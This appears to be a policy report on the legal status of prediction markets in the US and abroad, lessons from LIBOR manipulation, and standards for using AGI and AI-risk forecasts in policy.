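Kalshi and the CFTC argue that event contracts are swaps, a type of derivative that federal law puts under the agency's exclusive control. Utah and at least 44 other states disagree, and litigation has spread to more than 20 states, according to ABC News' *Utah asks to drop charges against Kalshi, founders* (2026). Many of these states object mainly to sports contracts, which they say evade their betting laws. Utah prohibits all gambling and regards prediction markets as gambling.

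Kalshi sued Utah in February 2026 to stop the state from enforcing those laws. A federal judge refused to block enforcement, and Kalshi appealed. On 28 October Utah's attorney general, Derek Brown, brought 14 criminal charges against the company and its co-founders, Tarek Mansour and Luana Lopes Lara. Thirteen were felonies, and 12 were for promoting online gambling, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *After Kalshi pulls out of Utah, state moves to drop criminal charges* (2026). Brown's office also asked a court to make Kalshi give up its Utah profits.

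The CFTC had separately sued Utah, but it became clear that the judge wouldn't step in immediately. Kalshi halted trading in the state on 23 November, affecting more than 177,000 users. The next day, Brown asked the court to dismiss the charges, and his office said it could refile them if Kalshi returned. Kalshi says it will keep fighting in court for the right to operate in Utah. It has also halted trading in Nevada and partly halted it in Michigan and Washington.

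Charging the founders was a new tactic, and it worked within four weeks. It also exposes a counterparty risk that the CFTC's rules don't address, which is that the people who run an exchange can be tried in state court even if its clearing house holds every dollar it owes.

AI contracts probably have a stronger legal basis than sports contracts. The federal definition of a swap covers payments that depend on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". A new model's release or an AI company's revenue fits that description much better than a football score does. But if the Supreme Court let states ban the sports contracts that Kalshi depends on, the company might drop its AI markets even though they were still legal. The court had received petitions on the dispute by 1 October, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Markets Under Federal Scrutiny* (2026).

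The New York State Gaming Commission ordered Kalshi in October 2025 to stop offering sports contracts without a licence, and Kalshi sued the commission in federal court. Weeks later, state assembly member Clyde Vanel proposed the ORACLE Act, which would restrict the event contracts that platforms may offer New Yorkers.

New York City's council opened a separate inquiry on 12 August 2026 into whether Kalshi, Polymarket, Gemini and Coinbase market themselves deceptively, particularly to young adults, according to CBS News' *New York City probing Kalshi, Polymarket and other prediction markets*. Rules on deceptive marketing could also matter to people who read forecasts, because Polymarket tells the public that its markets predict the future more accurately than polls or pundits, and no CFTC duty requires it to prove that.

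### The Senate's ban on death bets

On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced in March. John Curtis, a Republican, later became its only cosponsor. It was the first bill on prediction markets to pass either chamber, according to *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat* (Grigera Naón, 2026). A companion bill went to the House Agriculture Committee in March (BillTrack50). If the House doesn't pass the Act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will have to be reintroduced.

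According to Project Euthyna's *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act* (2026), which closely paraphrases the text, the Act would bar registered exchanges and clearing houses from handling contracts that expressly reference terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations, or any similar activity that the CFTC adds by rule. It would also bar them from handling contracts that, when listed, people would reasonably expect to resolve principally on an individual's death.

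Whether this would cover contracts on AI catastrophe depends on the words "an individual". An exchange could argue that they mean a particular person, such as Iran's supreme leader. But in US statutes a singular noun normally includes the plural, and Schiff's speech supports the wider reading. His examples included bets on whether a crew of astronauts would die, and he warned against rewarding bets on a "mass casualty event". So a contract on AI killing a large number of people would probably be illegal to list.

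| Contract | Barred under the Senate's text? |
|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2030 | Probably |
| An AI accident kills at least 100 people by 2028 | Probably |
| An AI failure causes $100 billion of damage | Probably not |
| US forces use a fully autonomous weapon in combat | Probably, as a US military operation |
| OpenAI announces AGI, or a company releases a model | No |
| The probability of extinction that an expert panel will give in 2028 | Probably not |

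The March version in the U.S. Senate's *DEATH BETS Act* (2026) covered any contract that "could otherwise be construed as correlating closely to an individual's death". This might have included the $100 billion contract, since a failure that large would probably kill people. The final text is narrower and requires death to be the main thing that decides the outcome.

Forecasters would lose nothing if extinction contracts disappeared, because the price of those contracts carries no information about extinction. They would lose something if contracts on smaller accidents disappeared, since the winners could collect and the price would roughly reflect the accident's probability. Schiff and Curtis would answer that nobody should profit from such deaths. The worry about incentives is serious for AI, where an insider who had bet on an accident might be able to delay a safety fix. According to Sen.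 Schiff's office (2026), the House sponsor pointed to more than half a billion dollars wagered on the timing of US strikes on Iran.

The ban would apply only to registered entities, so Metaculus, LEAP and Manifold could still run questions about deadly AI accidents. If the ban becomes law, forecasts on the most serious AI risks will come almost entirely from platforms outside the CFTC's rules.

Senator Chris Murphy's *BETS OFF Act* would damage AI markets far more. It also bans bets on events whose outcome somebody knows or controls in advance. A one-page summary from Rep. Ansari's office gives as examples the Academy Awards and the words a person will use in their next YouTube video. By that reasoning, the act would end bets on model release dates and on whether a company will announce AGI. Most contracts on benchmarks would probably remain legal, unless the developer already had the score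 when trading opened.

### Insider-trading law

Congress wrote commodity law for businesses such as grain merchants, which routinely trade on what they know about their own stocks and orders. Trading while knowing more than the other side is therefore not an offence in itself. But the CFTC's 2011 Rule 180.1 bans fraud in connection with swaps, and the agency and prosecutors treat trading on information taken in breach of a duty to its owner as fraud.

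An OpenAI employee who bets on a confidential launch date breaks that rule, because the information belongs to the employer. Prosecutors applied the same idea in charging the Google engineer with commodities fraud. A stranger who overhears the date on a train has no duty to OpenAI and probably breaks no law.

The hardest case, of which there is no known example, is an AI developer buying contracts on its own launch date. The developer would be using its own information, so it would not be betraying anyone's trust, and its trades might look like a merchant's hedging. Simply trading on its plans might be legal, but changing the launch date to win the bet could count as manipulation, and an exchange's own rules can forbid insiders from trading.

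Federal law sets a stricter rule for federal employees, who may not trade on non-public information that they get through their jobs and that could move a price. The rule would cover an official who tests a model before release and then bets on its launch. A Senate bill from Elissa Slotkin, Todd Young, Schiff and Curtis would explicitly apply such a ban to prediction markets, according to Capitol Releases. Courts are still deciding how the existing law applies to these platforms, including in the case against the soldier who bet on the Maduro raid.

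By August 2026, K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) described enforcement by the Justice Department and the CFTC as coordinated. In May, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, opened an inquiry and asked Kalshi and Polymarket for records on identity checks and suspicious trades, according to Legal Sports Report. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates company shares, is also watching prediction markets. *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026) reports that contracts on corporate earnings have raised the question of which agency is in charge. Contracts on the revenue of a listed AI company would raise the same question.

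### Outside the United States

Most other countries treat bets on events as gambling. In Britain, betting exchanges need a licence from the Gambling Commission. Licensed operators have to keep customers' money in a separate account and tell customers how well it would be protected in an insolvency, but "not protected" is one of the permitted answers. A separate regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, banned the sale of binary options (yes-or-no bets on financial prices) to ordinary consumers in 2019. Most EU countries restrict them similarly.

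Polymarket has had problems with gambling law in several places. It blocked French users in November 2024 after the French gambling regulator began examining it, and Singapore blocked the site in January 2025. Gambling regulators look at whether bets are fair and whether customers are harmed. They have no more reason than the CFTC to ask whether a ministry is quoting the odds as a forecast.

### Forecasts that no regulator covers

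All of these regimes depend on someone placing a stake. The table compares the duties of a CFTC-licensed exchange with those of a website or panel where nobody bets.

| Duty | Licensed exchange | Website or panel without stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid questions that are easy to manipulate | Required | Voluntary |
| Watch for manipulation | Required | Voluntary |
| File rule changes with a regulator | Required | No regulator to file with |
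| Keep records | At least five years | Voluntary |
| Punish use of inside information | Exchange rules and federal law | Employers' confidentiality rules |

Some general law still applies. A company that lies to its customers about its accuracy can face a deception claim. A client who buys forecasts can sue under the contract, but an official who reads a free forecast has no contract to sue under. A LEAP panellist who uses an employer's secrets in a forecast commits no market offence, because LEAP is not a market.

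There are reasonable arguments for leaving the law as it is. Users don't lose deposits when a Metaculus forecast is wrong. A licence would cost money that these organisations don't have, and small ones like QURI would probably have closed sooner. In the United States, a duty to publish only certain forecasts would also raise First Amendment problems.

Governments have regulated published numbers before, even when the publisher held no customer money. Libor, once the main reference interest rate for loans and derivatives, was calculated from a panel of banks' daily estimates of their own borrowing costs. After traders at several banks arranged false estimates, the EU passed a regulation on financial benchmarks in 2016. It requires benchmark administrators to manage conflicts of interest, publish their methods, and set out in advance what they will do if a benchmark changes or stops. LEAP also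 publishes a number based on a panel's estimates, but the EU rules apply only to figures that determine payments on financial products or measure the performance of investment funds.

When US federal agencies publish other people's numbers, the Information Quality Act of 2000 requires them to have procedures to ensure the quality of what they publish, and people affected by an error can ask for a correction. This duty falls on the agency, so the Act doesn't require the forecasting platform to keep a question running or to warn people who have already quoted it. Kalshi had to file its amended rule on deaths with the CFTC, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute chose to correct its wording on the 23% figure for rapid AI progress.

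## Standards for using forecasts in AI policy

No regulator checks a free forecast before an official quotes it, so officials have to set their own conditions. LIBOR, an interest rate set from banks' own estimates, offers a precedent. After it was manipulated, regulators wrote down what the publisher of such a number owes the people who use it.

### How banks manipulated LIBOR

LIBOR was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. In 2012 the British Bankers' Association, the banks' trade body, published rates for ten currencies and fifteen loan periods, according to HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012). Each rate was the average of the panel banks' estimates, excluding the highest quarter and the lowest quarter.

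Leaving out the highest and lowest estimates keeps an absurd estimate out of the average, but not a slightly dishonest one. If 16 banks submit estimates, the middle eight are averaged. If one of those eight is 0.02 percentage points too high, the published rate rises by 0.0025 points, and a trader due to receive LIBOR on $10 billion for three months gains $62,500.

The CFTC (2012) found that from at least mid-2005 to autumn 2007, traders at Barclays, a British bank, regularly asked the colleagues who submitted its estimates for rates that suited their bets, sometimes every day. One submitter replied "always happy to help". During the financial crisis, senior managers also ordered low estimates because high ones made Barclays look short of money. Barclays agreed to pay $200 million to the CFTC and $160 million to the US Justice Department, and the British regulator fined it £59.5 million.

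The managers' conduct is the closer parallel to an expert panel, because they had no bet to win. An AI company employee answering a survey on accident risk could understate the risk to protect the employer's reputation, and no trading record would show it.

Prosecutors also had trouble proving that an estimate was dishonest. Tom Hayes, a trader convicted of rigging LIBOR, served five and a half years in prison, according to CCRC's *Supreme Court quashes City traders’ fraud convictions*. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed his conviction and that of Carlo Palombo, who had worked on LIBOR's euro equivalent. 5SAH's *Supreme Court Judgment & Central Legal Errors* (2025) explains that the trial judges had told juries that an estimate influenced by trading interests was automatically not honest, when the juries should have decided that themselves.

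A forecast about 2040 is an opinion, so it would be hard to prove that the forecaster didn't believe it. A rule against having a stake in the answer is easier to enforce, because a stake leaves records.

### What regulators asked for afterwards

In its *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013), IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, set out 19 recommendations for anyone who runs a benchmark. Several would suit a forecasting platform with little change. For example, they make one organisation responsible for the whole process, even if it hires others to do parts of it. On Polymarket, the company writes the question and UMA's token holders settle disputes, so each can blame the other when the result looks wrong.

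The administrator should disclose conflicts of interest and make sure nobody's pay depends on the level of the benchmark. It should publish a short explanation with each figure, covering how large and active the market was, how widely the data ranged, and how much judgment went into the result. It should also give notice of changes to its method, handle complaints under a written policy, keep records for five years, and plan for the benchmark's end.

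Under IOSCO's Principles for Financial Benchmarks, an administrator should publicly report each year how far it complies and explain any departures. The principles were only recommendations, since most of IOSCO's members didn't regulate benchmark administrators at the time. It would be good for a panel like LEAP to publish the same kind of report, which might take a few days of staff time.

The comparison with financial benchmarks fails on the most important principle. IOSCO requires a benchmark to rest on an active market with real transactions, and LIBOR never really recovered from lacking one. The Wheatley Review recommended reforming LIBOR, because contracts worth at least $300 trillion depended on it, and dropping the rates backed by too few trades. According to the FCA, British regulators concluded five years later that the absence of active underlying markets was a growing problem.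 The Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024) records that the last LIBOR rates were published on 30 September 2024.

A forecast of AGI has no underlying transactions, and the trades that set a prediction market's price reflect traders' opinions. The nearest substitute for transaction data is a record of accuracy on similar questions, which doesn't yet exist for questions about 2040. A platform could therefore follow all of IOSCO's other principles and still have weaker support for its forecast than IOSCO asks of an interest-rate benchmark.

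There is also less reason to cheat on LEAP than there was on LIBOR. LIBOR determined payments automatically, so every trader with a LIBOR contract gained or lost when it moved, whereas nobody's loan repayment depends on LEAP's median. But the deterrent is weaker too. The CFTC and the British regulator fined three banks more than $2.6 billion in under a year for manipulating LIBOR, while a dishonest panellist risks little beyond a survey fee and some embarrassment.

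### What to require of a forecast

The table lists what a policymaker could ask for, a failure that each requirement guards against, and the nearest existing example.

| Requirement | Failure it guards against | Nearest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Full question text and criteria | The title of Kalshi's Khamenei contract left out the death clause | Metaculus, Kalshi and Polymarket publish their rules |
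| Named resolver and a route of appeal | UMA's voters decided that a company's disclosed bitcoin sale didn't count | Kalshi has a review committee, but it belongs to Kalshi's board |
| Disclosed funders, owners and bets | Meta, an AI developer, held talks about buying Kalshi | Open Philanthropy published its grants |
| Number of forecasters and their spread, or market depth | One trader propped up Romney's price on Intrade for hours | LEAP reports both numbers and ranges |
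| No trading by staff or resolvers | Some UMA voters had money on the disputes they judged | OpenAI bans bets that use its confidential information |
| Permanent archive | Metaforecast closed without an archive of past forecasts | Polymarket's international trades are on a public blockchain |
| Successor plan | Intrade closed every open contract before the outcomes were known | EU law requires one for financial benchmarks |
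| Several independent sources | One outdated starting figure pulled down many forecasts of AI revenue | Bright Line Watch shows five sets of forecasts together |

Question text is the easiest of these to provide, but people still leave it out. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* made nine predictions for the following year, and the last was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody can say what would count as a miss. The report's publisher is otherwise unusually willing to be scored, and graded the previous year's ten predictions as two right, five partly right and three wrong.

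For markets, the useful number is depth, meaning how much money it would take to move the price today. A platform with an order book can calculate this automatically and could show it with each price, for example "43%, and $6,000 of buying would make it 48%" (illustrative figures).

Disclosure should cover tools as well as money. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They also disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did the primary drafting of their own RAND report, with human researchers directing and checking it. This fits awkwardly with their recommendation, but the disclosure lets readers take it into account.

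The table leaves out the source used to settle a forecasting question because an official usually can't change it, but she can still ask who could tamper with it. *How Markets Price Reality*, a policy report by Goodell Ugalde, calls for protections for people who produce public facts, such as the Israeli reporter whom Polymarket bettors threatened. A platform could start by asking a source's permission, which the institute whose map was used to settle bets on Ukraine says it never gave.

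### What the requirements cost

Most of these measures take little work. The organisation already has the question texts, funders' names and participant numbers, so publishing them takes hours. Polymarket needed only a rule change to adopt a 60-second average for its bitcoin contract. Its list of approved proposers has the drawback that fewer people can propose an answer.

Recruiting independent forecasters is expensive. If all 339 of LEAP's experts earned the full fee, their fees would total $678,000 a year, before prizes and staff. A second panel with different members and a different funder would cost about the same, so a ministry that wants several independent sources will probably have to share the cost with others.

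A successor plan would cost little, even though it covers decades. Suppose that judging LEAP's electricity question for 2040 would cost $20,000 in 2041, in today's money. A fund that earns 2% a year above inflation would need about $15,000 now to cover it. A university or statistics office could hold the money along with the question text and forecasts. Doing the same for 100 long-dated questions would cost about $1.5 million, less than half the average yearly total of Metaculus's platform grants.

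Banning staff from trading makes forecasts somewhat less accurate just before an announcement. The case for banning resolvers is very strong because they can change how a question resolves. Outside appeals take time, and if appeals are free, nearly every trader who loses on a large position will file one. Requiring a deposit, refunded if the appeal succeeds, would deter most of these appeals.

### Matching the requirements to the use

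IOSCO wanted administrators to apply its principles in proportion to the risks a benchmark poses. Standards for forecasts need the same flexibility, because a wrong forecast does much more harm in some uses than in others.

When a report quotes a forecast as background evidence, the reader needs the question, the date, the spread and the number of forecasters. The International AI Safety Report gave its electricity figure without a range, which it could have added in one sentence. If the figure turns out to be wrong, the report's other evidence is unaffected.

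Emergency planners can use rough forecasts. A department deciding whether to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks would probably make the same choice whether the forecast probability was 10% or 30%. But it should check that its sources don't share a funder, a panel or a starting estimate, so that one mistake can't make it miss the risk entirely.

Dividing a budget is harder, because a shift of a few points in the forecast may change the split. For this, the department also needs a record of the source's accuracy on similar questions, and someone who will still be there to judge the outcome. Otherwise it can't learn whether to trust that source again.

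The most demanding use of a forecast would be as an automatic legal trigger. For example, a law could require AI developers to get a licence for each new model as soon as the price on a named market implies a chance above 20% of a serious AI accident within a year. This would prevent ministers from delaying action once the warning came. But it would also give a financial interest in the price to people who don't care whether it is accurate.

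Suppose the honest price is 23% and a licence would cost one developer $50 million in delays. By the earlier estimate, holding a typical Polymarket technology contract five points from its honest price for a month costs an expected $35,000. The developer would gain about 1,400 times what it spent by pushing the price down. A campaign group that wanted the licence rule could push the price up if the honest price were 17%. Before the law, either push would have produced a headline at most.

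A published threshold makes manipulation even cheaper, because everyone knows exactly how far the price has to move. When the price is 21%, moving it two points is enough, and a change that small is hard to detect.

More traders would help, because they profit by correcting manipulators, and defenders of markets would argue that a law would attract them. But the market would have to become about 1,400 times harder to move before the developer only broke even on manipulating it. Using the median forecast from three separate markets would force a manipulator to move two of them, which would raise the expected cost to perhaps $70,000.

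Panel forecasts can also be manipulated. A panellist who favours licensing could raise her estimate to bring the law into force, much as Barclays managers lowered theirs to protect the bank. LEAP's accuracy prizes would do little to deter someone who thinks the law would save lives.

Honest traders would also be unable to set an accurate price, because the price determines whether the law requires licences. Suppose the chance of an accident is 30% without licences and 10% with them. If the market price is 30%, the law takes effect and the chance falls to 10%. If the price is 10%, the law does not require licences and the chance is 30%.

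The solution is to ask for the chance of an accident if the licence rule does not take effect. A market on that question would have to refund everybody if the rule did take effect, and Alexander cites such refunds as one reason markets have been slow to offer conditional questions.

Sarma and colleagues prefer triggers that depend on observable events. They want governments to reassess their plans once AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or once AI automates more than half of AI research. These triggers avoid the circularity of using a market price, but AI companies hold most of the evidence on the automation of research, so a developer would have more direct control over that trigger than over a market.

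At present, a forecast should trigger at most a review, in which a named official has to examine the evidence and reply publicly within a fixed time. Somebody might still pay to start or prevent a review. If one review in five led to licences, preventing a review would be worth $10 million to the developer in the example. But a reviewer can check who moved the price and disregard it, which isn't possible when a statute sets a numerical threshold.

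### Two AGI forecasts tested

Metaculus's harder AGI question is probably the most quoted AI forecast. At some point between May and October 2026, its median date was 8 November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. A copy of the question on Manifold, a play-money market, is titled *When will the first general AI system be devised* and has shown an expected date of 2036.

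| Requirement | Metaculus median, November 2030 | Manifold price, 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Question text | Met: four published conditions | Met: the same conditions |
| Resolver and appeal | Partly: staff decide, using some judgment | Weak: normally the market's creator, with moderators as a backstop |
| Funders and conflicts | Partly: past grants are public, the current budget isn't | Partly: past grants are public, and the company seeks business clients |
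| Participation | Partly: 1,900 forecasters, but recent ones dominate | Not met: 23 traders |
| Staff trading | Little at stake | Little at stake, though a creator may bet |
| Archive | Partly: researchers can get data while the site runs | Partly: it depends on the company |
| Successor plan | Not met: the question can stay open until 2199 | Not met: the market runs to 2100 |
| Independent sources | Partly: LEAP gives about 2050 under another definition | Not met: it copies the Metaculus question |

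An official who printed the two dates side by side would suggest a disagreement that might not exist. The five-year gap may arise only because Metaculus gives a median and Manifold an average, and a few very late dates raise an average much more than a median. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2031 or 2049, the median would be 2031 and the average 2036.

The market figure is also easy to dismiss because participation was low. The page shows about 12,000 units of play money, worth roughly $120 in charitable donations at the rate in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment. A larger Manifold market, *AGI When?*, has a different weakness, which is that its chart doesn't show how the market would resolve if AGI arrived after the last date on offer. One trader worried about losing everything in that case, and other users had to explain the probable resolution in the comments.

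Metaculus does better, but 1,900 overstates the number of people behind its date. If the site weights dates as it weights probabilities, the newest 59 or so forecasts carry half the weight. This may be why the median moves so much. In about December 2024 it was January 2032, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and roughly two months later it was April 2030. In March 2026 it was September 2032, as Longterm Wiki recorded, and by the autumn it had moved 22 months earlier. Some of these moves surely reflect real news. Still, if a policy paper includes the line "Metaculus expects AGI in 2030" without the date of the forecast, it could be more than two years off the figure its readers find.

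Comparing a forecast with those on related questions is a useful check that takes two minutes. On the same list, the median date for "weakly general" AI is September 2027, and the median wait from then until superintelligence is 28 months. Together these put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Forecasters who had all three questions in mind would be unlikely to give those answers. The answers don't strictly contradict each other, though, because adding medians gives a rough estimate and only 357 people answered the question about the wait.

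LEAP is the best available second source, and it shows how much the definition matters. Lee reports that its experts gave a median date of 2050 for when AI would beat the top tenth of human experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Metaculus requires a robot that can build a model car and LEAP doesn't, so that requirement can't explain why LEAP's date is 20 years later than Metaculus's. LEAP's breadth and cost requirements probably explain part of the gap, and the rest may be a real disagreement about AI.

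An author can use the Metaculus median as background evidence if they write out the question. For example, they could write that Metaculus forecasters' median date for an AI system that passes four tests, including assembling a model car, is November 2030, with an even chance that it falls between 2028 and 2036. Neither the median nor the range is good enough to use for dividing a budget.

### Whether to use forecasts at all

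Some people think the effort of setting standards would be better spent elsewhere. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a forum post by a former top-ranked trader on Manifold, argues that effective altruists have put nearly $100 million into forecasting without demonstrably improving any decision. The author thinks forecasting survives because it is an enjoyable part of the movement's culture, and that if it were useful, funders would have paid more for forecasts on important questions than for platforms.

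The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that much of its influence is private. The institute says it has informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but can't share the details. The head of the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting to organisations, agreed that platforms and research had received too much money. At the time, the centre was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. It also corrected the post, which had wrongly said the centre received millions in grants.

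On the public evidence, the critic has the stronger argument. Outsiders cannot check the private examples, and both replies come from people whose organisations need clients or grants. The institute's chief executive also concedes that he was underwhelmed by how well experts and superforecasters forecast AI capabilities. His comparison with think tanks, whose influence is just as hard to trace, is fair, but the same argument would excuse almost any research.

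Still, the post is about what philanthropists should pay for, and a government can reach a different answer. For a government that spends $100 million a year preparing for AI, LEAP's fees would be worth paying if the forecasts improved that spending by 0.7%. Nobody has measured whether they do. Departments could record each decision that a forecast changed, which would settle the dispute better than more testimonials.

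Government planners who prefer scenarios to forecasts have a stronger practical case. GO-Science says that departments across the British government have used its scenarios and regularly ask for them. No one can show comparable use of Metaculus medians. Scenarios also can't trigger a law or reward anyone for manipulating them.

Scenario planning still relies on judgments of likelihood. GO-Science built its original set from five uncertain factors, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. Staff removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Calling a combination implausible means giving it a low probability without writing the number down, so nobody can check later whether staff removed the right ones. A sensible approach would keep the scenarios for testing policies and attach to each a few short-term forecasts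 that can be scored, such as the length of task that AI will be able to complete by next December.

AI forecasters are a newer challenge because they can answer any question in minutes for very little money. Alexander estimates that ordinary chatbots are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. If he's right, a ministry won't need a crowd of human forecasters for most questions.

The remaining gaps are in the questions policymakers care about most. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and people he spoke to there thought the systems still trailed the best humans. Causal questions are harder still. To separate a policy's effect from nine other yes-or-no factors, a system has to consider 1,024 combinations, and no study yet shows how well that works. The institute is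 testing this on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and compare the results.

AI systems also tend to underestimate AI, as humans do. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during the year. AI has since solved one.

Much better AI forecasters could replace Metaculus's crowd, but probably not its staff, because someone would still need to write questions, judge outcomes and keep records to show that the forecasters are good. The requirements for an AI forecast should also include the model's name and version, the instructions it received, and the spread of its answers over repeated runs.

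Finally, election markets have withstood several attempts at manipulation, and prices are harder to move in deeper markets, so some people expect markets to fix their own problems as they grow. But most of the growth has been in sport, and the AI markets are still small. Growth also raises the reward for tampering with the data source that settles a contract, since a bettor who can buy more contracts earns more from, for example, heating the thermometer that settles a weather bet. Polymarket's bitcoin contract was heavily traded, yet the company changed the settlement rule only after researchers published evidence that traders were exploiting it.
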